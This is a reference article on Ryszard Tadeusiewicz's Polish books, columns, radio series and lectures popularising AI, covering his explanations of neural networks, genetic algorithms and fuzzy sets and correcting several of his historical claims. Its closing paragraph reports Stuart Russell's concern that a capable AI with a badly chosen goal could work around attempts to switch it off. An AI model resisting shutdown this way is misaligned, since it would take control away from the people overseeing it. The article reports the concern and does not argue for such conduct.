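# Ryszard Tadeusiewicz's popular books, columns and lectures on artificial intelligence

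## Who is Ryszard Tadeusiewicz, and how has he brought AI to the general public?

Ryszard Tadeusiewicz (born 1947) is a Polish engineer and biocyberneticist who studies living organisms as systems that process information and control themselves. He has worked since 1971 at AGH, the technical university in Kraków, and was its rector from 1998 to 2005. For some fifty years he has also explained computers and artificial intelligence (AI) to people outside the field, in books for adults and children, newspaper series, trade magazines, radio talks and public lectures, nearly all in Polish. Within AI, he specialises in neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths (weights) of their connections. He was working on them in the 1970s, long before they became the basis of ChatGPT, so he took part in some of the history he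 describes.

### An engineer among doctors, lawyers and humanists

The fullest recent account of his career is *Historia potrafi zaskakiwać* ("History can surprise"), an interview with a biographical note (Kniaź, 2025) in Domena (2025), the magazine of the Polish Information Processing Society. Tadeusiewicz dates his first writing on AI, about neural networks and the automatic recognition of Polish speech, to 1973, when the control engineer Henryk Górecki took him into his institute. The institute also used AI methods at the Lenin Steelworks, Poland's largest metallurgical plant, to help introduce new technology between the steel mill and the rolling mill. From 1974 he worked with Kraków's Institute of Oncology on choosing the best therapy for especially difficult tumours. He had studied medicine alongside engineering and later headed two departments at the city's Medical Academy, one for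 biocybernetics and one for biostatistics and medical computing.

In 1976 Tadeusiewicz published a popular article, "Komputer w roli sędziego?" ("The computer as a judge?"), in the legal newspaper *Gazeta Prawnicza*. The article led the law professor Franciszek Studnicki to begin inviting him to lecture to law students at the Jagiellonian University.

It is harder to establish how early he was by Polish standards. He told Kniaź that his neural-network research was the first in Poland. The society's biographical note makes a similar claim. It credits his research and his textbook *Sieci neuronowe* ("Neural networks", 1993) with starting the field in the country, and his speech work of the early 1980s with laying the foundations of Polish speech technology. He is a founding member and an honorary member of that society, so the note is hardly independent. Tadeusiewicz (2023) also recalls questioning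 Professor Michalski about a device, apparently a perceptron, that Michalski and the computer designer Jacek Karpiński had worked on. Perceptrons are simple neural networks, and Karpiński's dates from the 1960s, so "first in Poland" probably has to mean something narrower, such as the first sustained research programme or the first textbook.

His offices matter here mainly because they gave him places to speak and publish. He belongs to both the Polish Academy of Sciences (PAN) and the separate, Kraków-based Polish Academy of Arts and Sciences (PAU). PAN made him a corresponding member in 2002 and a full member in 2013. PAU's note dates his membership from 1998, but he remembers 1999. In 1997, before he joined, PAU's commission on threats to civilisation asked him to explain to the academy's members, many of them humanists and artists, what was happening on the internet. He talked for more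 than an hour about "information smog", his term for online knowledge broken into fragments and mixed with deliberate falsehood.

### The books

AGH's *Books (monographs, textbooks and university lecture notes) written by prof. Tadeusiewicz* (2024) has 130 entries going back to 1974, though the last is numbered 126 because the numbering goes back partway through. New editions and translations count separately. Most entries are textbooks, lecture notes or monographs, but the list also includes his popular books.

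His early popular books followed the arrival of the home computer. *W stronę uśmiechniętych maszyn* ("Towards smiling machines", 1989) explores the border between biology and technology, and *Atari Logo – Komputerowe przygody* ("Atari Logo: Computer adventures", 1990) introduced a programming language on a home computer. *Informatyka? Ależ to bardzo proste!* ("Computer science? But it's very simple!"), written with P. Chrząstowski, went through two editions in 1994. Later in the 1990s he published primers on neural networks with sample programs, followed by *Społeczność Internetu* ("The internet community", 2002) and his main popular book on AI, *Archipelag sztucznej inteligencji* ("The archipelago of artificial intelligence", 2021).

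In 2015 Tadeusiewicz published two children's books, one about the laws of nature and one about household appliances, in a series of "fairy-tale excursions to the land of real science and technology". Their heroine is Asia, a young girl who explains things to her mischievous dachshund Ralf, such as why it is cold inside a refrigerator. In Radio Kraków's *Prof. Ryszard Tadeusiewicz* he said that he took many of the questions from his own daughter, now a physician. He wrote the books, he said, because modern children live in a cocoon of technology and will use it better if they understand it. He also admitted that he was thinking a little of his future students. In 2019 he published a book about AI for the same age group, *Alicja w Krainie Przyszłości – czyli jak działa sztuczna inteligencja* ("Alice in the Land of the Future, or how artificial intelligence works"), written with Maria Mazurek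 and M. Wierzchowski. French and German editions followed in 2020 and a Korean one in 2023.

*Krótka historia informatyki* ("A short history of computer science") came out in the same year as *Alicja* and reached its third edition in 2025. Its table of contents shows mostly a history of machines (Tadeusiewicz, 2019). It starts with the first calculating devices, Charles Babbage's mechanical computer and Ada Lovelace's program, and moves through integrated circuits and mainframes to microprocessors, the IBM PC and supercomputers. One chapter covers Polish computers, and the PC chapter includes a section on "personal computers and the Polish question". The final chapter is about how computers now interfere in everyday life.

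When Kniaź asked which people he would add to the book after six years, Tadeusiewicz named the four winners of the 2024 Nobel Prizes whose work involved neural networks: Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield in physics, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper in chemistry. He called all four computer scientists, though Hopfield trained as a physicist, and said that no technologist had won a Nobel Prize before them. *Powstanie i rozwój metod sieci neuronowych wpłynęły zasadniczo na rozwój sztucznej inteligencji* ("The rise and development of neural-network methods fundamentally influenced the development of artificial intelligence"), his slides for a talk at AGH, makes the same claim about technologists. The claim is wrong. Guglielmo Marconi shared the physics prize in 1909 for wireless telegraphy, and the electrical engineer Jack Kilby shared it in 2000 for his part in inventing the integrated circuit,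 which is the subject of chapter five of Tadeusiewicz's own book.

### Newspapers and magazines

His longest newspaper series on this subject is "Jak nauczyliśmy maszyny liczyć i myśleć za nas" ("How we taught machines to count and think for us"), in the national daily *Rzeczpospolita*. Part 45 appeared on 21 April 2023. The format suits readers who would never buy a computing book, because each part is printed with the day's news. According to Tadeusiewicz, the paper twice ran his articles on neural networks after the 2024 Nobel Prizes.

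AGH's *Journalism and commentaries* (2024) lists Tadeusiewicz's columns and comments as of July 2024. It has 270 numbered entries, two of them empty. Judging by the titles, 22 or 23 of the pieces deal with AI (the doubtful case is a 2009 article on getting computers to work out what pictures mean), and about 29 more deal with computing or the internet. Together these make up roughly a fifth of the list. The rest includes pieces on how to train engineers and who should pay for research, travel notes from Mexico and Malaysia, obituaries of colleagues, and several pieces about John Paul II.

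Fifteen of the AI items belong to a single course on neural networks, which ran monthly in the computer magazine *Enter* from January 1995 to March 1996. Most instalments filled about seven pages, and the material was demanding for a newsstand magazine. The course began with how to build a network and train a simple one, then moved on to backpropagation (the standard way to correct a network's weights after an error), image recognition and networks with feedback loops. Around the same time, he wrote shorter pieces for other readers. "Czy komputer może się uczyć?" ("Can a computer learn?") ran in the computing supplement of the daily *Gazeta Wyborcza* in December 1994, and in 1995 he asked in *Gazeta Bankowa*, a paper for bankers, whether neural networks would revolutionise their computing.

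The list has almost nothing on AI from after the course ended. In 2001 he wrote a light piece for AGH's staff bulletin, "Dusza w komputerze" ("The soul in the computer"), which he described in the subtitle as a not entirely scientific treatment of neural networks. Three later pieces on AI appeared in *Przegląd Techniczny*, a magazine for engineers, in 2007, 2008 and 2018. None of the entries for 2023 and 2024, the first years of ChatGPT, is about AI.

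The journalism list is a fair guide to his opinions on universities but a poor one to his work as an explainer, so it doesn't show that he had lost interest. AGH notes at the head of the list that about 20% of the items up to 1998 are missing because they can no longer be traced, and that more than two hundred popular-science publications are listed separately. AGH's *List of scientific articles and papers* (2025) makes the same distinction. The journalism list omits both the *Rzeczpospolita* series and the 1976 article on computers as judges, and the series, at least, would fit among the popular-science pieces.

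Kraków's regional dailies *Dziennik Polski* and *Gazeta Krakowska* published Tadeusiewicz's articles for years, on topics ranging from electronic paperwork in public offices to Einstein's formula. He also wrote for *Computerworld*, the weeklies *Polityka* and *Wprost*, and *Forum Akademickie*, which university staff read. He kept a blog on the news portal naTemat, and his 2014 article there on the worth of engineers also ran in *Przegląd Techniczny*.

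### Radio and lectures

Radio may be his steadiest outlet. According to Radio Kraków's *W kręgu nauki* (2022) ("In the circle of science"), he has contributed to that regional programme since the 1980s. His subjects vary. In Radio Kraków's *Audycja z dn. 11.02.2018 r* (2018) ("Broadcast of 11 February 2018"), he described the automation of cars, up to self-driving prototypes. In Radio Kraków's *W kręgu nauki* (2025), he continued a history of computing with IBM's machines, from vacuum tubes to the System/360 family. The station also carried a set of his mini-lectures on AI in 2021.

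"Technika dla laika" ("Technology for the layperson"), on the commercial network RMF, is shorter and faster. The series already existed in early 2022. Tadeusiewicz devoted twenty episodes to the history of AI, dated from 5 March to 28 April 2026. They range from 1 minute 37 seconds to 3 minutes 9 seconds and last about 45 minutes in total.

He begins with an episode on methods, then gives one to checkers and four to chess, ending with the computer that played Garry Kasparov. The second batch, from 31 March, turns to learning, with episodes on AI and the brain and on machines that begin to learn, three on the perceptron, one on Eliza (a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist) and one on what he calls a brake on the development of AI. The mid-April episodes cover Kohonen networks (which group data without being given the right answers), associative networks (which recall a whole pattern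 from part of it), genetic algorithms (which improve solutions by imitating natural selection) and networks with many layers. The last batch has two episodes on expert systems, which are programs that draw conclusions from rules written by human specialists, and ends with ChatGPT.

Judging by running time, this history reflects a veteran's view of the field, with more than ten and a half minutes on board games and under three on ChatGPT. No title mentions deep learning, the training of very large many-layered networks that produced most of the advances of the 2010s, though he may well cover it under another heading. Several topics come straight from the *Enter* course, including the Kohonen network, which he covered in seven printed pages in January 1996 and in 2 minutes 14 seconds thirty years later.

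His lectures reach people whom a computing magazine would not. In 1999 he gave the inaugural lecture at a college of management in Zamość, in eastern Poland. It was about the dark side of the internet, and the college printed it as a booklet. The Institute of National Remembrance (IPN) is a state body concerned with Poland's recent history. Its *„Giganci nauki”. Seminarium online dla nauczycieli przedmiotów humanistycznych* (2022) ("'Giants of science': an online seminar for teachers of humanities subjects") announces his opening lecture on forgotten Polish inventors. He also co-wrote a history of the AGH Open University, which appeared in the university's bulletin in December 2023.

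### One text, several audiences

Tadeusiewicz reuses some of his material across outlets and is open about it. Tadeusiewicz (2023) begins *Refleksje nad sztuczną inteligencją* ("Reflections on artificial intelligence"), an article for the engineering magazine *Napędy i Sterowanie* ("Drives and Control"), by telling readers that an earlier version appeared in *Nauka* ("Science"), PAN's quarterly. He explains that *Nauka* has a very small print run and goes mainly to members of the academy, while engineers who already use AI, or soon will, might want to read the same reflections. He says he made a fair number of changes and additions for them.

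The same magazine published *Archipelag sztucznej inteligencji. Część I* ("The archipelago of artificial intelligence. Part I"; Tadeusiewicz, 2020) the year before the book came out, and the article already refers readers to later "chapters". His 1997 lecture on information smog became an article in a PAU volume and a column in *Wprost* in 1999. PAU also collected more than a hundred of his newspaper columns in *W laboratorium naukowca i w praktyce inżyniera* ("In the scientist's laboratory and the engineer's practice"), which Radio Kraków presented in *W kręgu nauki* (2022). Readers of the book learn that Sumerian women invented beer brewing, and that the Polish engineer Mieczysław Bekker designed the car that American astronauts drove on the Moon.

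The practice lets him reach people who don't subscribe to *Nauka*, such as engineers in drive-systems plants. It also means that he has made fewer separate points about AI than his number of publications suggests, and that a claim that appears in four places may rest on one piece of thinking.

### Reception

Published praise for this work comes mostly from his hosts. The interviewer in *I've Churned My Lump of Butter* (2011), published in PAN's magazine Academia, told him that his "excellent essays" encourage readers to ask questions. Kniaź called the short history of computing more or less "canonical" among popular books for the industry. Radio Kraków describes him as a valued and award-winning populariser whose columns are favourites with readers and listeners, but names no award. The honours on record, including a high state decoration in 2019 and honorary degrees or professorships from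 fifteen universities, recognise his whole career.

Sales figures and independent reviews of the popular books are hard to find, but the editions and translations suggest that publishers at least saw a market. The short history had three editions, and *Alicja* had three foreign versions. A Moscow publisher brought out the archipelago book in Russian in 2023. *Społeczność Internetu* had three Polish editions (within a single year according to AGH, over three years according to the society's note) and appeared in German, Ukrainian, Russian and Slovak.

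## How does he explain what AI is and how it works?

Tadeusiewicz explains AI mainly through a map, which he drew in "Archipelag sztucznej inteligencji", a series of five articles in *Napędy i Sterowanie* from December 2020 to April 2021. The publisher Exit turned the series into a book of the same name at the end of 2021. *Biuletyn PTI nr 4/2021*, the bulletin of the Polish Information Processing Society, lists the book under "Lektury obowiązkowe" ("Required reading").

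His short definition of AI, a common one, is machine behavior that people would attribute to intelligence if a human did the same. He admits that this is loose. Teachers call a pupil intelligent for learning a subject and repeating it well, but nobody calls the internet intelligent, though it stores far more and repeats it exactly.

### An archipelago, not a continent

Tadeusiewicz thinks the name "artificial intelligence" suggests a single field, when it covers a collection of very different methods. Most of them have nothing in common, and there is no easy way to get from one to another. He attributes this to the history of AI, whose builders borrowed from symbolic calculation, brain research, psychology, animal experiments and observations of patients with brain disorders. Each source led to its own methods. His lecture slides *Rozwój sztucznej inteligencji* ("The development of artificial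 intelligence", Tadeusiewicz 2022) describe these methods as islands, which he calls "crumbs of knowledge on an ocean of ignorance" (translated).

The islands' shapes carry much of the explanation.

| Island | What he draws | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic methods (programs that manipulate symbols by rules, for example to prove theorems) | Steep shores and high, narrow peaks | Beginners need a lot of specialist knowledge. The programs solve hard problems, but each solves only one kind |
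| Neural networks | Gentle shores, high ground inland and two islets | Beginners can start at once and get better results as they learn more. The islets are Kohonen and Hopfield networks, which have special uses |
| Expert systems | A small islet with an old hut and a tall tower that casts a narrow beam | There is little theory and the methods are old. The knowledge is highly professional but narrow |
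| Fuzzy sets | An island in mist | Many everyday concepts have no sharp edge |
| Rough sets | Basalt columns, as at the Giant's Causeway in Northern Ireland | Coarse data make some different cases look the same |
| Ant algorithms | A narrow, high island with a huge tree and easy shores | They suit few kinds of problem, but some of these are very hard. Beginners have little trouble |

He shows why symbols mattered by comparing two formulas. A shopper can use 2 × 3 = 6 to work out what two kilos of potatoes cost at three zlotys each, but nothing more. An engineer can use m × a = F to work out how strong a car's engine must be, and a historian could use the same formula to estimate the mass of an executioner's sword.

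He compares methods that combine two islands to the Colossus of Rhodes, the ancient statue popularly pictured standing astride a harbour entrance. His example is neuro-fuzzy systems, which have one foot in neural networks and the other in fuzzy sets.

Researchers have built closer connections than that. *Głębokie samoorganizujące się grafy neuronowe* ("Deep self-organising neural graphs"), a project description from Poland's National Science Centre (NCN), contrasts neural networks, which usually perform better, with decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions and are easy to follow. The project's leader, the computer scientist Jacek Tabor, proposes a decision graph that a neural network trains by adjusting the probability of moving from one question to another. Decision trees have their own island in the book, so the project is closer to merging two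 islands than to building a bridge between them.

### Learning with a "teacher"

The simplest example on his 2022 slides is a network that learns to answer "man" or "woman". It first receives an input with the answer "man", then one with the answer "woman". After many such steps, it takes an "exam" on an input without an answer.

He puts "teacher" in quotation marks because he means another program. This program has a set of examples with their correct answers, but no method for working out the answers from the examples. It feeds an example into the network, compares the network's answer with the correct one and measures the error. A fixed rule then changes the weights to make the error smaller.

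The numbers that follow are this reference's own illustration. Take a single unit with inputs of 1.0 and 0.5 and weights of 0.4 and −0.2. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

0.4 × 1.0 + (−0.2) × 0.5 = 0.3

Suppose 1 means "man", 0 means "woman" and the right answer is "man". The error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A common rule changes each weight by the error times its input times a small number called the learning rate. With a rate of 0.2, the first weight rises by 0.2 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.14, to 0.54. The second rises by 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.07, to −0.13. The same input now gives 0.54 − 0.065 = 0.475, so the error has fallen from 0.7 to 0.525. In a network with several layers, backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error.

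Tadeusiewicz calls one pass through all the training examples an epoch and says that a network often needs thousands of epochs, or even hundreds of thousands. This applies to small networks trained on small tables of data, but developers of large language models usually train them on most of the text only a few times.

He explains well what can go wrong. In one example, a network predicts sulphur dioxide in a city's air from its temperature, factories, population, wind and rain. The network is useful only if it works for cities outside the table, since the figures for those in it are already known. A careful researcher therefore splits the examples at random, using 70–80% for learning and about 20% for checks along the way, and keeps about 10% for a final test if there are enough examples. (His upper figures add up to more than 100%.) At first the errors fall on both the learning and the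 checking examples. Later the network starts to fit the quirks of the learning examples, and the two error curves open like scissors, with the learning error still falling and the checking error rising. The researcher should stop training at that point.

### Fish and ants

He explains genetic algorithms using a population of cartoon fish. In the third article of the series, Tadeusiewicz (2021) says he doesn't know who drew them and hopes to find out so he can ask permission.

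Each fish has a "chromosome", a row of symbols that determine its physical features. The program starts with random chromosomes and gives each fish a score. In nature the score might be how much food a fish finds, but he suggests awarding points for looks. A simulated roulette wheel then picks the parents. Fish with higher scores get larger sectors of the wheel, so they tend to breed more often, while those with the lowest scores may never breed.

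Crossover cuts both parents' chromosomes at a random point and joins the pieces into new ones. Mutation, which is rarer, changes a single gene. In his drawing, a mutation gives one young fish whiskers, which crossover could not have produced because no fish in the parents' generation has them. The young replace their parents, and the cycle repeats until a fish scores well enough or the program reaches a set number of generations. In practice, the "fish" might be a bank's investment strategy or a way of running reservoirs to prevent floods.

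Some of this is oversimplified. He says each offspring gets half of each parent's chromosome, which is true only if the random cut falls in the middle. He also treats reaching the generation limit as failure, although the best solution found by then may be good enough to use.

A bigger problem is that on the 2022 lecture slides he writes that evolved solutions are better "as a rule" than those people think up, while in the article he wrote that they are sometimes better. The article is right, because genetic algorithms are heuristics, a kind of guided guesswork, and he says himself that heuristics aren't guaranteed to find the best solution, or any solution. Where people already have an exact method, as they do for finding the shortest route on a road map, evolving candidate routes takes longer and may give a worse answer.

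He gives a similar explanation using ants. An ant leaves a trail of pheromone, a scent that other ants tend to follow and that soon evaporates. If there are two ways to the food, an ant on the shorter one completes its trail first. More ants follow it and add their own scent, until most ants go that way. Simulated ants can search for good routes through a network of points in the same way.

On one slide Tadeusiewicz writes that ants' pheromone trails "usually" mark the shortest route, and soon afterwards that ants "always" choose it. Only "usually" is correct, because each ant chooses partly by chance, and the first few may happen to take a longer route and draw the others after them. Evaporation makes it easier for the colony to abandon a bad trail, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

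### Students, youth and the cancer joke

He introduces fuzzy sets by first describing a sharp one, the students of AGH. Applicants are admitted if they have enough points and rejected if they are even one point short. In the second article of the series, Tadeusiewicz (2021) remarks that anyone who has served on an admissions committee knows the pleas of applicants who just missed the cutoff.

"Youth" has no such threshold. Nobody can name the day it begins or the minute it ends. This becomes a practical problem if a bank's board orders cheaper loans for young people. The bank's computer can calculate a customer's age to the day, but the age doesn't settle whether the customer is young.

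The solution is a membership function, μ, which gives 1 for full membership, 0 for none and values in between for doubtful cases. Formally, he defines a fuzzy set A as the pairs of each object x and its degree of membership:

A = {(x, μ_A(x)) | x ∈ X}

In an example made up for this report, membership in "youth" is 1 at age 25 and falls in a straight line to 0 at 35. A 28-year-old customer then has a membership of (35 − 28) / (35 − 25) = 0.7. By Tadeusiewicz's rule for negation, the same customer is "not young" to the degree 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the customer is also a "medium earner" to the degree 0.4, Tadeusiewicz's simplest rules give the smaller value, 0.4, for "young and a medium earner" and the larger, 0.7, for "young or a medium earner".

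The bank still has to decide what to do with a value of 0.7. It could offer 70% of the discount, but if it gives the loan to everyone above 0.5, it is using a sharp cutoff again.

The example is standard. UMK, the university in Toruń, also uses "young" in its AI course slides, where the sharp version cuts off at 20. Tadeusiewicz's curve for "medium earners" is more original. It rises steeply, because people who escape poverty soon accept that their earnings are average, and falls slowly, because people above average are reluctant to admit that they earn a lot. He gives no data for this.

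Tadeusiewicz uses few formulas, since each one supposedly loses half the readers. In *Archipelag sztucznej inteligencji* (2021), he even apologises for them in a heading that introduces more about fuzzy logic, "unfortunately with a few mathematical formulas" (translated).

Rough sets, invented by the Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak, deal with cases that the data can't separate. In the article's small hospital table, patients 2 and 5 have the same symptoms but only one of them has COVID, so a program given only these symptoms cannot diagnose both correctly. Patients 1, 3 and 6 clearly belong with the COVID cases, while 2 and 5 form the boundary.

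He explains expert systems by describing how one is built and used. A knowledge engineer, who is a computer scientist with some training in psychology, interviews a specialist such as a doctor and records rules of the form "if A, then B" in a knowledge base. Some knowledge is lost at this stage, because specialists can't put everything into words and engineers don't understand or record everything they hear. Users then describe their problem in ordinary language through an interface, and an inference subsystem links facts and rules until it reaches an answer. An explanation subsystem can show the whole chain of reasoning.

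Another part is a store of general knowledge, which he explains with a joke. Doctors asked an early medical system how to destroy a patient's cancer, and the answer was to kill the patient. No specialist had thought to supply a rule against it. Tadeusiewicz says the story may not be true but the problem is real.

### Does the map still hold?

The book, which came out about a year before ChatGPT, has a separate chapter on language that covers speech recognition, word-frequency dictionaries, dialogue programs and translation. Neural networks, which he treats as a different island of AI, now do most of this work.

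The map made this possible from the start because it mixes methods with tasks. Kobyliński and Ogrodniczuk, in *Inżynieria lingwistyczna* ("Language engineering"), define language processing as the computer analysis, generation and understanding of recorded human communication, with web search, voice assistants and translation as everyday examples. Language processing is therefore a group of tasks, and any method might turn out to be the best at them. Neural networks and genetic algorithms are methods, while pattern recognition and games, which also have their own chapters, are closer to tasks.

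A second difficulty is that Tadeusiewicz counts games, including Go, among the successes of symbolic methods. But as ICM, a computing centre at the University of Warsaw, explains in its lecture slides, AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, so it belongs with the Colossus. In 2020, Tadeusiewicz illustrated the narrow peaks with a chess program that can't play checkers. By 2018, however, AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero had played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at master level. It used the same algorithm for all three games, though it had to train separately for each.

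He drew deep learning as a huge island, still hazy on the horizon. That placed it much too far away, because by December 2020 it was already the leading method for recognising images and speech and for translation. In 2025 he told Kniaź that ChatGPT had taken him completely by surprise, and that he could not comprehend the GPT models' move from text to pictures, video and original programs.

The map is still sound as a list of methods. Readers who know only chatbots can learn from it that AI also includes fuzzy sets and ant algorithms, which work quite differently from neural networks. But it is a poor guide to how much each method matters now, or to how hard it is to move from one kind of problem to another.

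### Learning by running programs

He wrote two primers for readers who would rather experiment than study theory. The first was *Elementarne wprowadzenie do sieci neuronowych z przykładowymi programami* ("An elementary introduction to neural networks with sample programs", 1997). The second, with three co-authors, was *Odkrywanie właściwości sieci neuronowych przy użyciu programów w języku C#* ("Discovering the properties of neural networks using programs in C#", 2007).

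The 2007 book and its programs are free online. Beginners can run the programs unchanged at home and watch how a network behaves, while programmers can use the source code to build networks into their own software. The gentle shores on Tadeusiewicz's map stand for this. He counted more than 66,000 downloads by the end of 2020. A Moscow edition followed in 2008 and an American one in 2014. In the slides for his Nobel talk, he is pleased that Russians "from Kaliningrad to Vladivostok" (translated) learned the subject from a Polish book, and complains at the end that nobody at AGH appreciates it.

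His other evidence for the popularity of neural networks is much weaker because it relies on the number of web pages that match a search, including copies, advertisements and several pages about the same project. In the first article of the series, he reports that a Google search for "neural networks application" found 129 million documents. He argues that researchers write up only their successes, so people must have used networks successfully more than a hundred million times.

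### From Hephaestus to Stockholm

Tadeusiewicz likes to begin the history of AI with Greek myths. In his 2023 essay for engineers, he starts with the golden maidens of the *Iliad*, machines built by the god Hephaestus that, he says, could walk, sing and wait on guests. (In Homer they mainly support the lame god as he walks.) Talos, a bronze giant who ran around Crete and threw rocks at hostile ships, reminds him of modern combat robots. Medea disabled Talos so that Jason could land, which Tadeusiewicz sees as an example of people destroying the benefits of AI for their own ends.

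He jokingly describes Pandora as a clay robot with too little intelligence, who opened her box and became the first AI to harm people. But in Hesiod's version, Zeus sends her to punish humanity for the theft of fire, so the harm comes from her makers' intentions, not from a lack of intelligence.

He moves from myth to Alan Turing's paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which proposed testing a machine by whether a judge can tell its conversation from a human's. He uses the paper to question the usual claim that AI began at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, though he credits the conference with bringing together 20 scholars for eight weeks to define the field and agree on a name. He recalls that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky long disputed who had thought of the name. He says McCarthy did, probably at the start of the meeting, but it was already in the title of the funding proposal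 both men signed in 1955.

His Nobel talk tells the story of neural networks through the people who missed the prize. He first lists Nobel-winning biologists whose findings about the nervous system contributed to neural networks, from Ivan Pavlov to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. (The slides attribute Pavlov's 1904 prize to his work on conditioned reflexes, but he won it for his work on digestion.) He then turns to four researchers who died long before 2024. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells mathematically in the 1940s, but people had to calculate the weights of their networks and set them by hand. Donald Hebb proposed a rule for learning. Frank Rosenblatt then built the Perceptron, in which small electric motors turned the dials that served as weights.

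Tadeusiewicz says in the talk that Minsky argued in *Perceptrons* (1969) that such networks were good for nothing and blocked research on them for more than ten years, until John Hopfield dared to take them up again in 1982. Hopfield's network can restore a whole picture from a noisy or partial one. However, Minsky and his co-author Seymour Papert proved limits for simple perceptrons, not for every network. Money did become scarce, but Tadeusiewicz's claim that nobody dared to study networks conflicts with his own account of writing about them in 1973. In the same talk, he dates his start in the field, and Poland's, to the early 1990s.

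Tadeusiewicz feels sorry for Paul Werbos, who worked out backpropagation but received no prize. He dates Werbos's work to 1986, but Werbos had already described the method in his 1974 thesis. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

In the talk, Tadeusiewicz then turns to AlphaFold2, the program for which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received their share of the chemistry prize. It predicts a protein's shape from the order of its building blocks. This matters because, by his figures, biologists had found the shapes of about 170,000 proteins in 60 years of experiments, out of more than 200 million. He leaves out David Baker, who received half of the chemistry prize for designing new proteins by computer.

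### What he cannot explain

Tadeusiewicz says that explanation has limits, even with these stories and drawings. He told Kniaź that in the 1990s he put a lot of effort into understanding how his own networks worked. For simple tasks, he could look at the weights in each layer and get a rough idea of how the network's ability developed during training, but this stopped working as the tasks became harder. He admits to several "spectacular" failures to understand networks that solved problems he couldn't solve himself as a computer scientist, though he says he may just have been unlucky.

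He therefore had to warn users that he was giving them a black box, a system whose answers they could use without being able to follow how it reached them. He thought they had to check every answer, because the system might give a wrong one at any time and nobody would know why. He had been less cautious in the magazine series, where he wrote that users can trust a network in practice once it has passed the final test on unseen examples. Such a test shows how often a network is wrong on similar cases, but not which of its next answers will be wrong. Users can catch those errors by checking each answer, but this is only worthwhile when checking takes less work than finding the answer without the network.

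He says many researchers now settle for a weaker kind of explanation. They tell users what an answer means, how to use it and when to be careful, but not how the system arrived at it. He thinks full explanations are still possible for expert systems, decision trees and some uses of ant algorithms, but impossible or very fragmentary for the most widely used systems, which learn from large sets of data.

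## What does he say about exaggerated claims for AI and about fears that it threatens humanity?

Tadeusiewicz mocks people who promise too much for AI, and he is just as impatient with famous scientists who warn that it could destroy humanity. His estimate of what machines can do has changed considerably since 2011, and not always in the same direction.

### The sin of pride

When Academia asked him in 2011 whether AI could become comparable to human intelligence, he said that computers were far faster but that brains still had one advantage, creativity. By this he meant making something from seemingly nothing, such as a scientific theory or a piece of music. He added that machines might one day do this too.

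He exaggerated the difference in speed by saying that nerve impulses travel at tens of centimetres per second. The fastest human nerve fibres carry them at around 100 metres per second.

In the same interview he told the story of the General Problem Solver, a program by Herbert Simon, J.C. Shaw and Allen Newell, as a tale of angels who fell from heaven through pride. As he tells it, AI had so many successes by the early 1970s that the three decided to build an electronic genius to answer any question, and it "never solved a single problem". The moral is fair, but he has the facts wrong. They began the program in 1957, before most of those successes, and it did solve small formal puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves discs between pegs, though it failed at being general. The lesson of the archipelago is much the same, that each method suits its own kind of problem. This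 view may partly explain why he was later surprised by a program that would talk about anything.

### Hawking, Musk and the open letter

By April 2022, when Tadeusiewicz lectured on the prospects of AI, journalists had asked him many times whether robots would take over the world. He thinks Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk are mistaken in their warnings about AI, and he responds on his slides by looking at their backgrounds. He describes Hawking as an eminent astrophysicist whose only contact with AI is using it to communicate, and Musk as the creator of reusable rockets who has not worked on AI.

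The argument is probably older than the lecture. Image links in the slides date from November 2017, and he writes about Hawking, who died in March 2018, in the present tense.

Tadeusiewicz is right about Hawking, who used a distant and much simpler relative of ChatGPT but did not build such systems. *Is Stephen Hawking right to worry about artificial intelligence?* (Dowe, 2014) describes the BBC interview in which Hawking gave his warning. Hawking had motor neurone disease, and the interview also covered his new communication system, which predicted his next word from the words he had used before. Tadeusiewicz is wrong about Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, in December 2015. He would have been right to say only that Musk isn't an AI researcher.

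A bigger problem is that Tadeusiewicz answers Hawking and Musk but not Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Tadeusiewicz himself lists Russell next to Hawking as a signatory of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

Besides Russell, the prominent signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all leading figures in neural networks. Hinton has since gone much further than the letter. In 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and in the same month he and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Tadeusiewicz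 celebrates both men in his Nobel talk.

The list of names includes people in the field, so the claim that the worry comes from outside it is wrong. This doesn't prove the warnings right. LeCun thinks that fears of extinction are badly exaggerated, and Tadeusiewicz could have cited him.

Tadeusiewicz also gets the letter's contents wrong. On the 2022 slides he says it presents AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity, and in his October 2023 essay he calls it an appeal to abandon work on AI. The signatories in fact recommend more research, aimed at making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and write that AI might help to end disease and poverty. The closest they come to alarm is a phrase about avoiding "potential pitfalls".

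He may have confused it with another letter from the institute in 2015, which Hawking and Musk also signed. That one did call for a ban, but only on autonomous weapons.

The research letter was public by January 2015, when Galef (2015) announced it for the institute in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. *AI Magazine* printed it that December under the names of Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015). The ten listed authors do not include Hawking or Musk.

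### Smarter than people, but no direct threat

Later in the 2022 lecture, Tadeusiewicz says there is no doubt that machines with AI will soon overtake people intellectually. He argues that machines are getting wiser faster than people are, as chess programs have already shown, and that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) adds to the effect. He concludes that AI will not threaten people directly and that the real problem is unemployment.

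The two claims can both be true. The best chess program beats every human player and endangers nobody, because it can only choose moves. If machines overtake people only in separate, narrow jobs like this, people can stay in charge of the whole. But Tadeusiewicz doesn't limit his forecast to narrow jobs, and the slides contain no reason why machines that are smarter in general would be harmless. Russell worries about that case. He thinks a very capable system with a badly chosen goal could do great harm without malice, because it would work around any obstacle, including attempts to switch it off.

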